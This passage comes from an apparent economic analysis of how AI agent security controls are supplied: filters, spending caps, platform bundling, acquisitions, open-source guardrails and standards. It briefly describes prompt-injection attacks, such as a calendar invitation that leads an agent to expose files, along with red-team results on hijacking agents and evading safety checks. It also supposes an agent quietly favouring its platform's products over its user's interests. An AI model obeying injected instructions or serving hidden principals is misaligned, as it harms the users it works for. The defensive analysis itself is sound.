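Buyers need such schemes more for some controls than for others. The table lists controls roughly from easiest to hardest to verify. The order is a judgement, and individual products will differ.

| Control | What a buyer can check directly | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Whether it blocks a payment, or a series of payments, above the cap | Whether the agent can reach money by another route |
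| Stop function | Whether a running task halts | Whether anyone will use it in time |
| Rollback | Whether it restores a damaged test copy | What to do about emails and payments already sent |
| Permission | Whether it refuses a forbidden action | Whether allowed actions can do harm in combination |
| Audit log | Whether it matches a known test run | Whether it captures what a future investigator will need |
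| Identity check | Whether it rejects a false credential | Whether a criminal controls a genuine account |
| Sandbox | Whether it withstands known escapes | Whether it withstands unknown ones |
| Approval gate | Whether the agent waits | Whether the approver notices a bad request |
| Injection filter | How many known attacks it catches | How many new attacks it catches |

A control's value is easy to prove when somebody can state its rule in advance and ordinary software can enforce it. In one test in *Approve What, Exactly?*, splitting a payment into small pieces always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one. A buyer could repeat that test in an afternoon. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for keeping secrets and found a similar contrast. Every arrangement that relied on the language model to protect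 itself eventually failed, while a software check that inspected each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That check had a much narrower job than an injection filter, which has to recognise any harmful instruction in any wording.

The surveys suggest that injection filters are easier to buy than spending limits. We would expect the reverse if hidden quality were the only reason controls are missing. Hidden quality may explain why filters are not better, but a deployer probably has to write its own payment cap, more likely because providers expect little revenue from selling one.

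### What sellers can do about it

A *warranty* can signal quality to buyers because it costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one. Suppose a filter's seller promises $500,000 to any customer who suffers a successful attack. If the filter cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the promise costs the seller an average of $5,000 per customer each year, compared with $10,000 if the filter does nothing.

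A warranty fails if one new attack defeats the filter everywhere. A seller with 1,000 customers would then owe $500 million, which a small company could not pay. If a seller with a bad filter expects to go bankrupt in such a case, it can offer the warranty as cheaply as a seller with a good one. Customers with a warranty may also give their agents looser permissions, so the seller will probably exclude losses caused by the customer's own settings. The two may then argue over what caused a loss, with only a patchy audit log as evidence. Warranties are much simpler for a payment cap, since the seller can promise to refund anything above the limit, but buyers have less need of one there because they can test a cap themselves.

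Sellers can also *publish tests*. In theory, once the best sellers publish their results, buyers think worse of those that don't, and eventually all but the worst have to follow. Erlei and colleagues note that in practice companies reveal favourable results and withhold the rest. A test is more convincing if the tester keeps the attacks secret and the seller publishes the failures. Anthropic did some of this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. After Apollo found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tried it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across these and the attacks Anthropic had seen, the proportion that got through fell from 12% to 7%. That 7% is probably more useful to a buyer than a perfect score, because it gives some idea of what the other controls have to handle. Anthropic still chose the tester and decided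 what to publish, a weakness that independent certification is meant to address.

*Bounties*, or rewards for finding flaws, can measure security in money. Anderson and Moore explain that the cost of finding a new flaw is a reasonable measure of how secure a product is. If a seller offers $50,000 for a working attack and nobody claims it for a year, finding one probably costs a skilled attacker more than that, provided skilled people tried. In 2006, two firms were already buying flaws in ordinary software, but they did not publish their prices, so buyers of the software learned little about its security.

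A reward for a single successful attack would be less informative for agents, because somebody would probably claim it quickly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so a seller could usefully publish the number of attempts per success, or the reward at which people stopped submitting new attacks.

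Bounties can also harm outsiders. In the contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A good seller that pays for attacks and lets the details out too early could protect its own customers while exposing its rivals' customers.

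## What happens when platforms include controls in their products

When a platform bundles a control with its product, it includes the control in the product's price instead of selling it separately, so customers no longer have to decide whether it is worth paying for. Bundling can protect firms that would never have bought the control, but it can also ruin a company that sells a better one.

### How a free filter displaces a better one

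Suppose prompt injection costs a deployer an average of €50,000 a year. An independent company sells a filter that prevents 90% of this loss. The filter is worth €45,000 a year to the deployer and costs €30,000, so the deployer buys it. Then the platform that runs the agent adds its own filter at no extra charge. The platform's filter prevents only 70% of the loss, all of which the independent filter also prevents. Keeping the independent filter would now save the deployer only another €10,000 a year, which is less than its price, so the deployer cancels it.

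The deployer saves money, because it used to pay €30,000 and lose another €5,000 on average, and now it pays nothing extra and loses €15,000. Outsiders whom the agent might harm are worse off, because the weaker filter lets through three times as much harm.

A filter that works differently from the platform's would not help its seller much. If the two fail independently, the separate filter prevents 90% of the €15,000 in expected losses that the platform's misses, or €13,500. Even a perfect filter would be worth only €15,000, so the seller would have to cut its €30,000 price by at least half or find customers with larger expected losses. If the separate filter also stops everything the platform's does, it is worth €30,000 only to deployers with expected losses above €150,000, compared with about €33,000 before the platform included its own.

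Those larger customers may lose the better filter too. Say the seller has 900 customers like this deployer and 100 with expected losses of €200,000 each, and its researchers cost €15 million a year. The 900 leave, and the other 100 will pay at most €40,000 each, or €4 million in total. The seller therefore closes, and its former customers' losses rise by €13 million a year.

But a small firm with expected losses of €20,000 would never have paid €30,000 for a filter, and the platform's filter saves it €14,000. Total losses fall if the platform has more than about 930 such customers, so the effect on safety depends heavily on how many customers had no protection before.

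### What happened to antivirus software

Microsoft began selling an antivirus subscription in 2006, replaced it with a free download in 2009, and built antivirus software into Windows 8 in 2012. The built-in software runs unless the owner installs another product, so it protects people who would never have bought one. This eased the problem Varian described, that people would not pay to protect strangers. Varian proposed making network operators liable. Anderson explains that operators could then press customers to install protective software or include it in the subscription. Microsoft included antivirus software without that liability, presumably because infected computers made Windows less attractive.

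The effect on rivals is harder to judge. Norton and McAfee still sell consumer antivirus software, often packaged with other services such as identity monitoring. Companies such as CrowdStrike built large businesses by detecting intruders on company computers, which takes more than a basic virus scanner. Microsoft sells its own advanced product for this. But Avast and AVG were giving away antivirus software before Windows 8, so Microsoft's bundle was not the only pressure on paid products.

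Rivals also depended on Microsoft's cooperation. In 2017 the Russian company Kaspersky complained to European competition authorities about how Windows 10 treated other firms' antivirus software. It dropped the complaint after Microsoft agreed to changes, including giving rivals more time to prepare for Windows updates.

Built-in agent controls may replace less of the market for separate products than built-in antivirus did. A known virus is harmful on almost anyone's computer, but a $50,000 payment may be routine for one manufacturer and fraudulent for another.

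### What platforms include and what costs extra

Microsoft's Agent 365, a service for overseeing a company's agents, shows how cheap a bundled control can become. It went on general sale in May 2026. According to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Agent 365 Goes Live as Company Unveils E7 Suite* (2026), it costs $15 per user per month on its own and is also included in a larger suite called E7. Pollock (2026), in *Microsoft unifies E5, Copilot and Agent 365 into single solution*, gives the suite's price as $99. E7 also includes the E5 office and security package, the Copilot assistant and a set of identity tools called Entra Suite.

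The reseller Cloud Factory lists E5 at $57 per user, Copilot at $30 and Entra Suite at $12. These add up to $99, the same price as E7, so a company already paying for all three could switch to E7 and get Agent 365 at no extra cost. Microsoft planned to raise E5 to about $60 in July, and at that price the same company would save about $3 per user by switching. A company with only E5 and Copilot would pay about $9 more per user for E7, which also includes the identity tools. A service similar to Agent 365 from an independent seller would cost more than that upgrade if it were priced at $10 per user. These are list prices, and large customers may negotiate.

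Such an offer mostly helps companies that already spend heavily on Microsoft. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, calls the suite's price high despite the discount. Other companies also reserve some protection for better-paying customers. The Agent Security Index notes that Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, helps customers on all its plans find the AI services they run, but charges enterprise customers extra to detect prompt injection.

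Sellers have long left inexpensive features out of basic products so that customers will buy the more expensive version. Anderson quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit, who argued in 1849 that railways left third-class carriages without roofs to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling in third. A roof costs little, and so does running an existing filter for one more customer. Unless a platform includes a control in its basic product, bundling won't bring that control to people who would never buy it.

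The table compares Microsoft with four other platforms, using the Agent Security Index for the cloud filters.

| Company | Built into its own agents | Optional or at extra cost | Use with other companies' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Approval gates and a stop function in its invoice agent | Agent 365; Prompt Shields, an injection filter | Agent 365 covers agents built on other platforms |
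| Amazon | Not covered by these sources | Bedrock Guardrails, which customers attach to their agents | Guardrails can check other companies' models |
| Google | New limits on its security agents | Model Armor, an injection and data-leak filter | Model Armor works with any model |
| OpenAI | Default sandbox in Codex; approval for some ChatGPT Agent actions | Guardrail modules in AgentKit | Any website can verify ChatGPT Agent's signed requests |
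| Anthropic | Sandbox, blocked commands and auto mode in Claude Code | Users can write their own rules | Auto mode reviews only Claude Code's actions |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* that Google's new limits apply to agents that hunt for threats and fix software flaws. The three cloud companies have the controls that most clearly extend to rivals' systems. They have a commercial reason for this, since a customer that uses a competitor's model can still pay them to check it.

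### Anderson's claim about timing and lock-in

Anderson and Moore claim that platform companies commonly neglect security while they build their market position, then add too much of it to lock customers in. The early neglect follows from the economics of software. A platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, costs a lot to create but little to copy, and is hard to leave. Such markets tend to produce one dominant company, so competitors hurry to attract users and application developers, and strict security slows those developers down.

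Platforms can also benefit from controls that make it more expensive for customers to leave. In the theory Anderson uses, a company's customer base is worth what it would cost all those customers to switch to a competitor. A security feature that added $100 to the switching cost for each of a million customers could be worth $100 million to the platform, even if it stopped no attacks.

Anderson's example from 2001 is Microsoft Passport, which let about 40 million people use one login on many websites. Websites that accepted Passport had to run Microsoft's server software, because Microsoft had altered a standard login protocol. A later release supposedly fixed this, but the websites still could not use their own login servers. Passport never dominated the web, so an attempt at lock-in can fail.

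The first half would be more plausible if agent platforms offered weak or optional controls while competing for customers, then stronger ones once customers had committed themselves. Strong controls from the first release that made the product somewhat less convenient would count against it. The second half would be more plausible if customers lost their rules, agent identities and logs when they left a platform, and less plausible if they could take these with them.

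The evidence on whether platforms add controls early or late is mixed. Builder platforms mostly made guardrails optional. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* cites a late-2025 survey in which 24% of organisations already used agents regularly and another 50% were testing them. Agent 365 went on general sale months later, and Directions on Microsoft expected it to gain features that were unfinished at launch. This resembles the attitude Anderson summarised as shipping on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3. But a company may also need to watch agents fail before it knows which controls to build. OpenAI sandboxed Codex by default while competing hard for programmers, which is evidence against general neglect of controls.

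There is less evidence of deliberate lock-in. The cloud companies' willingness to cover rivals' systems counts against it, although a platform that covers rivals' agents can still be hard to leave. Cloud Factory quotes Microsoft as saying that agents can have their own identity, email and file storage in Microsoft's systems. To switch platforms, a manufacturer with 200 such agents would have to recreate their accounts, permissions and approval rules. The more outside agents it managed through Agent 365, the more it would have to move. Lock-in is more likely to come from identities and permissions than from injection filters, because replacing a filter might require only changing which service checks the text.

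Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, suggest that an agent's memory and personalisation may also tie customers to a platform. They add that agents could help customers compare offers and switch, if the agents can get the necessary information.

### When platforms compete on security

Anderson's reasoning is strongest when one platform dominates. Arce (2019), in *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition*, examines two platforms that compete for users. If a platform blocks attacks with probability *p*, its expected value to a user is

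*pU* + (1 − *p*)*Û*,

where *U* is its value when no attack succeeds and *Û* is its value after a successful one. Suppose the larger platform is worth 100 intact and 40 after an attack, and blocks 80% of attacks. Its expected value is 88. A smaller rival with fewer applications is worth 90 intact and 40 after an attack, so it has to block 96% to match that. Competition therefore forces the smaller company to offer better security, as long as it can afford to.

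But if the larger platform blocks 90% of attacks, its expected value rises to 94, and the rival could not stay in the market even with perfect security. In Arce's model, each platform raises its security when the other does, but if the cost drives one out of the market, the other has little reason to keep its security high.

The model assumes that users know how often each platform blocks attacks, but buyers of agent controls usually do not. If nobody can check these rates, a platform might compete by advertising security rather than improving it. The model also assumes that each user chooses one platform, whereas companies often use several. Arce expects that allowing users to choose several would weaken competition between the platforms but make a monopoly less likely.

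### Who is buying agent-security companies

Much of the bundling in 2025 and 2026 came from security companies that bought smaller ones. F5, which manages and protects traffic to companies' applications, made at least three such deals. In 2025 it announced that it would pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which makes guardrails (Al Bawaba, *F5 to acquire CalypsoAI to bring advanced AI guardrails to large enterprises*). Techzine reports that in 2026 F5 bought SurePath AI, whose software finds AI tools that employees use without approval. On 3 December F5 announced that it would pay about $700 million for Zenity, which tracks what each agent is meant to do.

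F5 explained its purchase of Zenity with the example of an agent that follows a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation and exposes files it has permission to open. In *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026), F5's product chief, Kunal Anand, argues that neither company could handle this well alone, because F5 can block traffic but does not know the agent's purpose, while Zenity knows the purpose but can enforce limits only through its connections to other companies' platforms.

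In November, CrowdStrike agreed to a much larger deal to buy the network-security company Zscaler for shares worth about $43.9 billion. CrowdStrike says the combined company will protect both the computers where agents run and the connections they make. It also plans to sell its products to about 8,000 Zscaler customers that do not yet have them, through a single contract. Zscaler does far more than secure agents, so the price doesn't measure the value of agent controls.

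Other buyers wanted narrower products. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), the analyst Jonathan Care says Cisco bought Astrix, 1Password bought Apono and Check Point bought Cyata to try to add identity controls to larger products. Anaconda, which supplies software to Python programmers, bought Enkrypt AI to add security and compliance tools, according to *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026).

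Most of these buyers do not make the leading models or run the main agent platforms. They can squeeze independent sellers just as the platform in the €50,000 example can, but they have less reason to favour Microsoft's agents over Google's. A customer could still become dependent on the security company, particularly if one contract and one set of records cover everything.

### The case for a lasting independent market

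Investors are still funding independent companies. AIR Security, whose firewall checks agents' add-ons for malicious instructions and excessive permissions, emerged from stealth with $50 million (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Rein Security raised $25 million a month later (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*). The Economist's *AI agents lie, cheat and steal* reports that the valuation of Cyera, which sells protection against data leaks and unauthorised tool use, quadrupled to $12 billion in 18 months.

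Funding is weaker evidence than sales, because investors may profit by selling a start-up to a larger company. Care says investors favour AI because they think they can sell their stakes there. In the third quarter of 2026, funding for security start-ups rose about 50% from the previous quarter while the number of deals fell. Early-stage companies still raised $1.16 billion in 62 rounds, so new firms were getting money as well as established ones. The prospect of an acquisition may also encourage people to develop controls that platforms would otherwise copy.

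Products that work across several platforms have a clearer reason to survive, because a free control on one platform overlaps with only part of what they do. Veza's access controls connect to agent systems from Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). SecurityBrief UK describes a similar attempt by Cyera to cover cloud services, business software and employees' computers. But the companies that make these products may not stay independent. ServiceNow, a business-software company, announced in December 2025 that it would buy Veza.

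Care expects this difference to determine which products last. He thinks standalone prompt-injection detection will disappear into gateways and model providers' own guardrails. He expects the lasting product to control what an agent may do at the moment it acts, based partly on whom it is acting for. He compares this to fraud prevention, where companies first sold separate tools for recognising devices or applying rules, and a market formed when buyers wanted to combine the signals before approving a transaction. This is one analyst's forecast, but it fits the arithmetic, since a separate control keeps its value where the bundled one leaves large losses.

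### What bundles tend to leave out

Such losses are likely when an agent works across platforms. The manufacturer's agent might read an invoice in Microsoft's email service, check the order in Salesforce and pay through a bank. Each company could enforce its own permissions and keep its own log, but none would see the whole transaction. Otto notes that products like Zenity's can enforce limits only as far as each platform allows, and that agents rarely stay on one platform.

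The bundle may also lack controls that limit damage. Cloud Factory, a reseller, lists a register of agents, risk detection, approval workflows and activity records in its description of Agent 365. It does not mention a payment cap or rollback, though its description may be incomplete. Deployers often have to build those two controls themselves.

Platforms have even less reason to supply controls on their own conduct. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for companies whose interests an agent serves alongside its user's, perhaps without the user's knowledge. Suppose the manufacturer asks an agent to choose a cloud service, and the agent favours the one its platform sells. The agent could do this without exceeding the permissions the manufacturer gave it, and the platform's log might not record why it chose that service. Comparing the agent's recommendations with independent prices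 would be a useful check, but the platform could lose sales by including it.

Platforms sometimes invest in technology that could restrict them. In October 2026 Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, which uses hardware to protect sensitive data while AI systems work on it (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). This kind of technology can hide data even from the company that operates the computers. But it would not stop an agent from recommending its maker's products, and customers would still need a way to verify that the data is protected.

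An independent seller can offer a check on a platform only if it can get the information it needs. If the seller gets that information through the platform's connections, the platform can restrict them. The seller can depend less on the platform by watching network traffic, but a request to buy an overpriced service looks much like any other purchase there.

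## Open-source projects as suppliers

An open-source project can supply a control without charging for it, while an independent seller has to charge enough to stay in business. The project's licence lets anyone copy, use and change the code for free, so one good payment cap or sandbox could serve every deployer, as long as somebody keeps the code working.

### Why free code still needs money

Suppose an engineer writes a payment cap that works with every popular agent framework. Writing it takes $60,000 of the engineer's time, and keeping it working as the frameworks change takes another $50,000 a year. A thousand deployers use it, and each saves $2,000 a year by not maintaining its own. Together they save $2 million a year, and $50 a year from each would cover the upkeep.

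But the cap is a public good, so a deployer can use it without paying. If the other 999 deployers pay, the project will probably keep going without the manufacturer's $50, and if none of them do, $50 won't be enough. The engineer could charge for the cap instead, but some deployers would then go without it even though supplying them would cost nothing.

A large user can change this. If one bank saves $80,000 a year, it can pay for all the upkeep and still gain $30,000, while everybody else uses the result for free. As in the best-effort case, free controls therefore tend to depend on a few large companies.

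### Who owns the free controls

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules, in a language called Colang, for when a model should answer, refuse or use a tool. Meta's LlamaFirewall is part of PurpleLlama, a family of free security tools. Guardrails AI offers a hub of ready-made checks on the text that enters or leaves a model. The Agent Security Index lists Guardrails AI as acquired or owned by a parent company. Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, a product review updated in October 2026, recommends NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI as maintained options. The evidence that Meta's tools are maintained is older and weaker. *LLM*, sekaigate's list of security projects, shows the date 31 March 2026 beside PurpleLlama.

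Microsoft's free toolkit covers more of the nine controls. According to *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (Microsoft, 2026), the toolkit's policy engine checks every action before the agent carries it out, and the check almost always takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Other parts give agents cryptographic identities, collect approvals from several people and shut an agent down in an emergency.

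The manufacturer could use the policy engine to block any payment above $10,000. A daily cap might take more work, because the engine is stateless and keeps no record of earlier actions. To catch five invoices of $9,900 each, the manufacturer would probably have to store the day's total elsewhere and include it in each request.

Microsoft put these checks in the path of the agent's actions because "Optional security tends to go unadopted". But the toolkit is a framework-level control, so developers still have to choose to use it.

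| Project | What it enforces | Licence | Owner | Recent maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Developers' rules on topics, safety and attempts to evade a model's restrictions | Apache-2.0 | NVIDIA | Active in October 2026 (Cankurt) |
| LlamaFirewall | Filters for malicious text | Open source | Meta | Parent project dated March 2026 (sekaigate) |
| Guardrails AI | Checks and corrections on input and output | Open source, with a commercial version | A parent company (Agent Security Index) | Active in October 2026 (Cankurt) |
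| Agent Governance Toolkit | Action policies, identity, approval and emergency stop | MIT | Microsoft | Version 3.5.0, a public preview, in May 2026 |

The Apache-2.0 and MIT licences both let companies use the code in products they sell.

### Why a company gives a control away

A company can profit from a free control by selling something that customers use with it. Economists call such products complements, and making one cheaper usually raises demand for the other. Suppose a cloud company spends $3 million a year on a free toolkit. If the toolkit persuades customers to spend another $10 million running agents in its cloud, and 40% of that is profit, the company gains $4 million, more than the toolkit costs. If they spend only another $5 million, it gains $2 million, which doesn't cover the toolkit, and has a reason to stop funding it.

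Microsoft's toolkit fits this pattern. It works with frameworks from LangChain, Google and OpenAI, but the announcement recommends Microsoft's Azure cloud as the fastest way to deploy it. NVIDIA sells the chips that many AI models run on, so it can benefit from almost anything that makes companies more willing to deploy agents. Meta, which released its Llama models for others to build on, has a similar reason to make them easier to deploy safely. Its stated aim for Purple Llama was to "level the playing field" for developers, as quoted in Willison's *Announcing Purple Llama*.

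The motive affects what a company builds. Meta's first release, which came before LlamaFirewall, included a guide to responsible use, a model for classifying unsafe text and a set of security tests. Willison was disappointed that the release mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly.

Other companies can sell services through a free control. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing GenAI with AI Runtime Security and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails* describes how customers can connect the security company's commercial detection service to NVIDIA's free software. This makes NVIDIA's software more useful and helps Palo Alto Networks reach developers who already use it. But a company may lose interest in maintaining a free control if it also sells a product that does much the same job.

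### What happened to LLM Guard

The start-up Laiyer AI created LLM Guard, a free injection filter that also looked for personal data, passwords and toxic language. It had 15 scanners for text going into a model and 20 for text coming out. According to Help Net Security's *LLM Guard*, the creators wanted it to become the market's preferred open-source security tool and also planned a paid cloud version.

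In January 2024 Protect AI (2024) announced that it had bought Laiyer AI and would offer a commercial version of LLM Guard with more features. By then, users had downloaded the free library more than 13,000 times and its detection models 2.5 million times in 30 days. In May 2024 the company told users on the project's page, *LLM Guard*, that it was constantly improving the software.

LLM Guard's last release came out on 19 May 2025. Two months later, Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI, and in October it announced that it had finished integrating Protect AI into Prisma AIRS, its commercial AI security platform. The LLM Guard repository was archived on 9 July 2026, so people can read and copy it but not change it. The Agent Security Index reports, citing the project's introductory README file, that nobody develops or maintains LLM Guard any longer. Cankurt adds that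 Protect AI's notice also covers the detection models.

Releases of LLM Guard stopped before Palo Alto Networks completed the acquisition, so the change of ownership does not explain why they stopped. The planned commercial version may already have drawn effort away from the free one, or the new owner may have seen no reason to revive it. The MIT licence still allowed people to use and copy the code, but it did not oblige anyone to keep improving it.

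pepy.tech still recorded about 270,000 downloads of *llm-guard* in 30 days in mid-2026, a year after its last release. Some of these downloads came from automated systems that reinstall software for every test, so the number of companies affected was probably far smaller.

In *LLM Guard Is Archived*, Ben gives companies that use LLM Guard three options. They can replace its scanners with other free software, maintain their own copy, or send their traffic through a gateway that does the checking. Ben's employer, Grepture, prefers the last option, which is unsurprising because it sells such a gateway. Ben also advises companies to start by listing the scanners they use. This is sensible whichever option they choose, because Ben estimates that most teams use only about four of the 35.

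At least one developer has published a maintained copy, or fork, of LLM Guard. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* lists fixes for two security vulnerabilities in software that LLM Guard depends on and for a bug in the prompt-injection scanner. The fork's code is under one person's account, so users who switch to it depend on an individual instead of a company.

Archiving matters more for some controls than for others. A rule that blocks payments above $10,000 will still catch an $11,000 payment in five years, although someone may have to update its connection to the bank. Injection filters lose effectiveness sooner because attackers adapt, so LLM Guard's detection models will probably catch a shrinking share of attacks unless someone retrains them.

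### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

A foundation can hold a project on behalf of many companies, so that no single owner can abandon it. It may also collect money for upkeep. The history of OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, is a useful test of how well this arrangement can work.

On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers remotely steal passwords and private encryption keys. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that it exposed an estimated 24–55% of popular websites with encrypted connections. At the time, OpenSSL had nearly 1,500 unresolved issues and no policy for handling vulnerabilities.

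OpenSSL received only about $2,000 a year in donations, which acmqueue calculated would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote in an essay republished by Zeus News that most of its income came from contracts, although it had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Customers mostly paid for particular features or certifications, and very few paid for code review or general maintenance. About $100,000 of signed contracts were waiting because no qualified developer was free to do the work.

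Marquess said that only one member of the OpenSSL team, Stephen Henson, had no other full-time job, and he thought the project needed at least six such people. In the week after Heartbleed, roughly 200 people donated about $9,000, mostly in gifts of $5 or $10. Marquess argued that companies and governments should pay instead, because they used OpenSSL extensively and took it for granted.

Some companies then helped fund OpenSSL. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time developers and a code audit. Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to 15 members, four of them funded full-time.

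Walden estimates that code changes rose from about 46 a month to about 169. The developers removed old code, began reviewing every contribution and increased the number of automated tests from 42 to 152 over several versions. People found 91 vulnerabilities between 2014 and 2016, but only five were in code written after Heartbleed. Known vulnerabilities therefore rose mostly because people had started looking for them.

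Heartbleed brought the project attention as well as money, so the study cannot separate their effects. The study covers only this one unusually important project, and only one developer agreed to an interview. Still, the four salaries are a plausible reason for much of the improvement, since the project had lacked people to do this kind of work.

OpenSSL has since found a steadier source of income. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) has 21 staff and gets all its revenue from commercial support contracts, under which customers pay for help when something goes wrong. In 2014, Marquess considered these contracts the most useful because the developers would usually have fixed the same problems anyway. A separate OpenSSL Foundation (2024) relies on sponsors and donors. Although many companies use OpenSSL, the foundation named only seven that had made significant contributions in its 2024 financial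 year.

According to OpenSSL's contributor statistics for 2025, the Corporation's staff made about 32% of all code changes and the Foundation's staff about 18%. Other companies made 29%, and individuals made the remaining 21%. Individuals carried out only 2% of reviews, so reviewing depends much more on paid staff than writing code does.

Funding OpenSSL did not solve the problem for other projects. In 2014, acmqueue warned that many others were still in trouble and that money for security tends to arrive after a disaster. A free tool that caps an agent's payments and has 1,000 users may never attract enough customers for paid support, and it probably won't cause a failure famous enough to attract emergency funding.

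### What foundations pay for today

The Linux Foundation (2025) set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to support free software for agents. It began with three projects: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol; goose, an agent from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. These projects make agents easier to build and connect, but none of them exists mainly to restrict what an agent can do.

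The new foundation has plenty of money by open-source standards. According to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*, the foundation started with eight platinum members paying $350,000 each, 18 gold members paying $200,000 and 23 silver members paying $10,000. That comes to about $6.6 million. In February the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added another 18 gold and 79 silver members, which would raise the total to about $11 million at the same prices.

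The FreeBSD Foundation (2026), which supports a free operating system, received a $250,000 grant for one resident security engineer. At that price, the Agentic AI Foundation's $11 million would pay for 44 engineers, but its membership fees also pay for branding, events and administration.

The largest members have the most say. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* promises each platinum member a seat on the governing board and influence over the budget and the approval of new projects. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are platinum members, and all three sell injection filters. They have good reason to pay for a common way to connect agents to tools, because it helps all of them. They may be less keen to fund a free filter that competes with their own, though Microsoft's toolkit is evidence that a platform will sometimes give away controls.

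Security foundations spend money more directly on protection, but in smaller amounts. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records $663,248 for 14 technical initiatives. That averages about $47,000 each, and the total would pay for fewer than three engineers at FreeBSD's price. The Apache Software Foundation budgets nearly $3 million for infrastructure, security and legal help to hundreds of projects, so the average project's share is less than $15,000.

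Microsoft hopes to move its toolkit to a foundation and has been talking to several. The move would make it harder for one company to close the project, and rivals might contribute more if Microsoft no longer owned it. But if Microsoft also withdrew its programmers, the toolkit could have nobody to update it, even under a foundation.

### The cost of running free software

Even well-funded code needs people to set it up and operate it. If the manufacturer installs Microsoft's toolkit, somebody has to decide which payments need approval, connect the policy engine to the bank and test whether the agent can get around it. If a faulty rule blocks every supplier invoice on a Friday night, somebody has to be available to find out why and decide whether to turn it off.

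Suppose the initial work costs $30,000. After that, an engineer spends one day a week on rules, updates and alerts, at $35,000 a year, and being on call adds $15,000 a year. If a commercial service charges $30,000 a year and leaves $10,000 of work for the manufacturer's staff, the free software costs $10,000 a year more, even without counting the initial work. A company with 20 agents might find the free software cheaper, because the same engineer could look after all of them.

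Free controls vary in how much work they leave to their users. Cankurt warns that NeMo Guardrails suits teams with the budget to maintain its Colang rules. Ben estimates that LLM Guard's scanners based on AI models each add between a tenth of a second and several seconds of delay, and notes that users had to host those models and adjust their sensitivity. A library like this checks only the text that a developer remembers to send to it. DEV.co's *llm-guard* advertises paid help with deploying and customising LLM Guard.

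Deployers also have to test and install updates. Microsoft warned in May 2026 that versions of its *Agent Governance Toolkit* issued before general release might break existing installations, so a careful deployer would test each one first. In the quarter before mid-2026, nearly 39% of LLM Guard downloads were of old versions, although the latest had been available for free for a year. After the Heartbleed bug was disclosed, the hundred most popular websites installed the fix within 48 hours, while less popular ones took longer. All of them could get the same free code, but the most popular sites probably had more people ready to install it.

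A deployer also bears the loss if a free control fails. Software under the MIT licence comes "as is", without a warranty, and the licence excludes the developers' liability for damages. The manufacturer can buy support from somebody else, but it still loses the $50,000 if the free filter misses a fraudulent invoice.

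## Standards bodies and certifiers as suppliers

Many deployers can use the same free code to cap payments, but that code isn't enough for a bank to recognise the agent requesting a payment. The bank and the agent's maker must first agree on how the agent identifies itself. Buyers also can't tell from free code alone whether the cap works. Standards bodies write agreements on such matters, and certifiers check whether products follow them.

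### What a standard can supply

People use the word "standard" for at least four different things, and each helps with a different cause of underprovision.

| What it supplies | Example for agents | Cause it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared interface | One way for every agent to sign its requests | Divided responsibility and lock-in | Whether the agent behaves well |
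| A minimum list of controls | "Keep an audit log" | Divided responsibility | Whether each control works |
| A test method | An agreed way to attack an injection filter and report the result | Value that is hard to prove | Who pays to run the test |
| A certificate | An examiner's statement that a product passed | Value that is hard to prove, for buyers who cannot test | Whether the examiner was strict |

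None of these makes a company count other people's losses, but a standard can still protect them by making safety controls cheaper. The manufacturer declined to buy an approval gate that cost $40,000 a year because it would reduce the company's own losses by only $30,000. If a shared format for approval requests let one gate serve all its agents and cut the cost to $28,000, the manufacturer would buy the gate, and its customers would be safer too.

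The main cost of writing a standard is people's time. Companies pay their own engineers to sit on the committees of private standards bodies, so large platforms can take part in all of them, while a small parts supplier probably takes part in none. Taxpayers fund the work of public bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes its guidance for free.

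### Why the first adopter matters

A minimum list is useful to the first company that follows it, but a shared interface may be useless until others adopt it. Suppose adoption costs a company *c* a year. The company gains *a* from it even if nobody else adopts, and up to *b* more as others join. If *x* is the share of others that have adopted, adoption pays when

*a* + *bx* > *c*,

or when *x* exceeds (*c* − *a*)/*b*.

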